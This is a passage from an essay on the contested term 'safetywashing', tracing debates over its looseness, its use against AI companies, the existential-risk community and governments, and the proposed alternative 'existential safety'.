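Some people objected to the word "safetywashing" because it sounds like an accusation, however it is defined. One participant in the fellowship argument compared the situation to bumping into a stranger on a crowded train and crushing their food. Someone told "you smashed their food" will look round and be sorry, while someone told they are being held accountable will only be baffled. Others answered that a scientist who provides respectable research for a tobacco company is responsible for the effect, even if they have persuaded themselves that it is harmless. Rohin Shah and Shimi's readers had much the same dispute in 2020, without using the word.

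### Whose safety

A commenter on Vaintrob's post objected that the word is too loose. Anyone can measure a company's carbon emissions or look at how it treats its animals, the commenter argued, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so the word might become a "bludgeon" against people who see the problem differently. The commenter gave the example of a researcher who finds the arguments about extinction flimsy and works on preventing harm from existing systems. This researcher would be making AI safer but could still be accused of safetywashing. Vaintrob didn't want to create more bludgeons, but doubted that the right answers about food or the climate were as clear as the commenter implied.

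The commenter's worry has some support in how people use the term "AI safety". *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) examines the simple view that AI safety is any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. Researchers in the field may believe they use the term this way, but according to the paper they do not in practice, for example when it comes to work on algorithmic bias or misinformation. If insiders apply the word "safety" more narrowly than they realise, they are likely to see safetywashing where others see a different kind of safety work.

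Critics soon turned the word against the existential-risk community itself. After the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, AlgoSoc's *'Safety Washing' at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) presented the views of Roel Dobbe, a safety specialist at Delft University of Technology. Dobbe argued that software becomes dangerous when it is too complex for anyone to vouch for, and that the harm comes from how people and other systems use it. Training a model on human feedback may therefore make it more reliable without making it safer. He considered a "safe frontier model" a contradiction in terms and thought talk of extinction gave the companies cover. Hoffman had complained that short-run work was being passed off as safety. Dobbe's complaint was nearly the opposite, but each relied on their own idea of what "real" safety work would be.

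By 2025 people were also applying the word to governments. *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing*, an unfinished draft on the Effective Altruism Forum, used it for that year's AI summit in Paris, where safety had gone from the sole subject to one of five. The writer thought officials felt obliged to mention safety but not to do anything about it. A commenter was surprised that the draft did not discuss Anthropic, given how many people in the community had worked for AI companies or had money in them. The commenter noted that effective altruists do not found companies to do dangerous virology more responsibly than their competitors. Harcourt's *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* gives a similar warning about ethics, that criticism of AI can let people avoid looking at their own responsibility.

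Several people proposed a narrower term to fix the looseness. Andrew Critch suggested "existential safety" under Scholl's post, and both Vaintrob and the commenter who feared that "safetywashing" would be used as a bludgeon liked the phrase. It would at least distinguish how a chatbot behaves from whether humanity survives. But it would not have settled the 2017 argument, because Hoffman and Christiano were both talking about extinction and still disagreed about whether OpenAI's work made it less likely.
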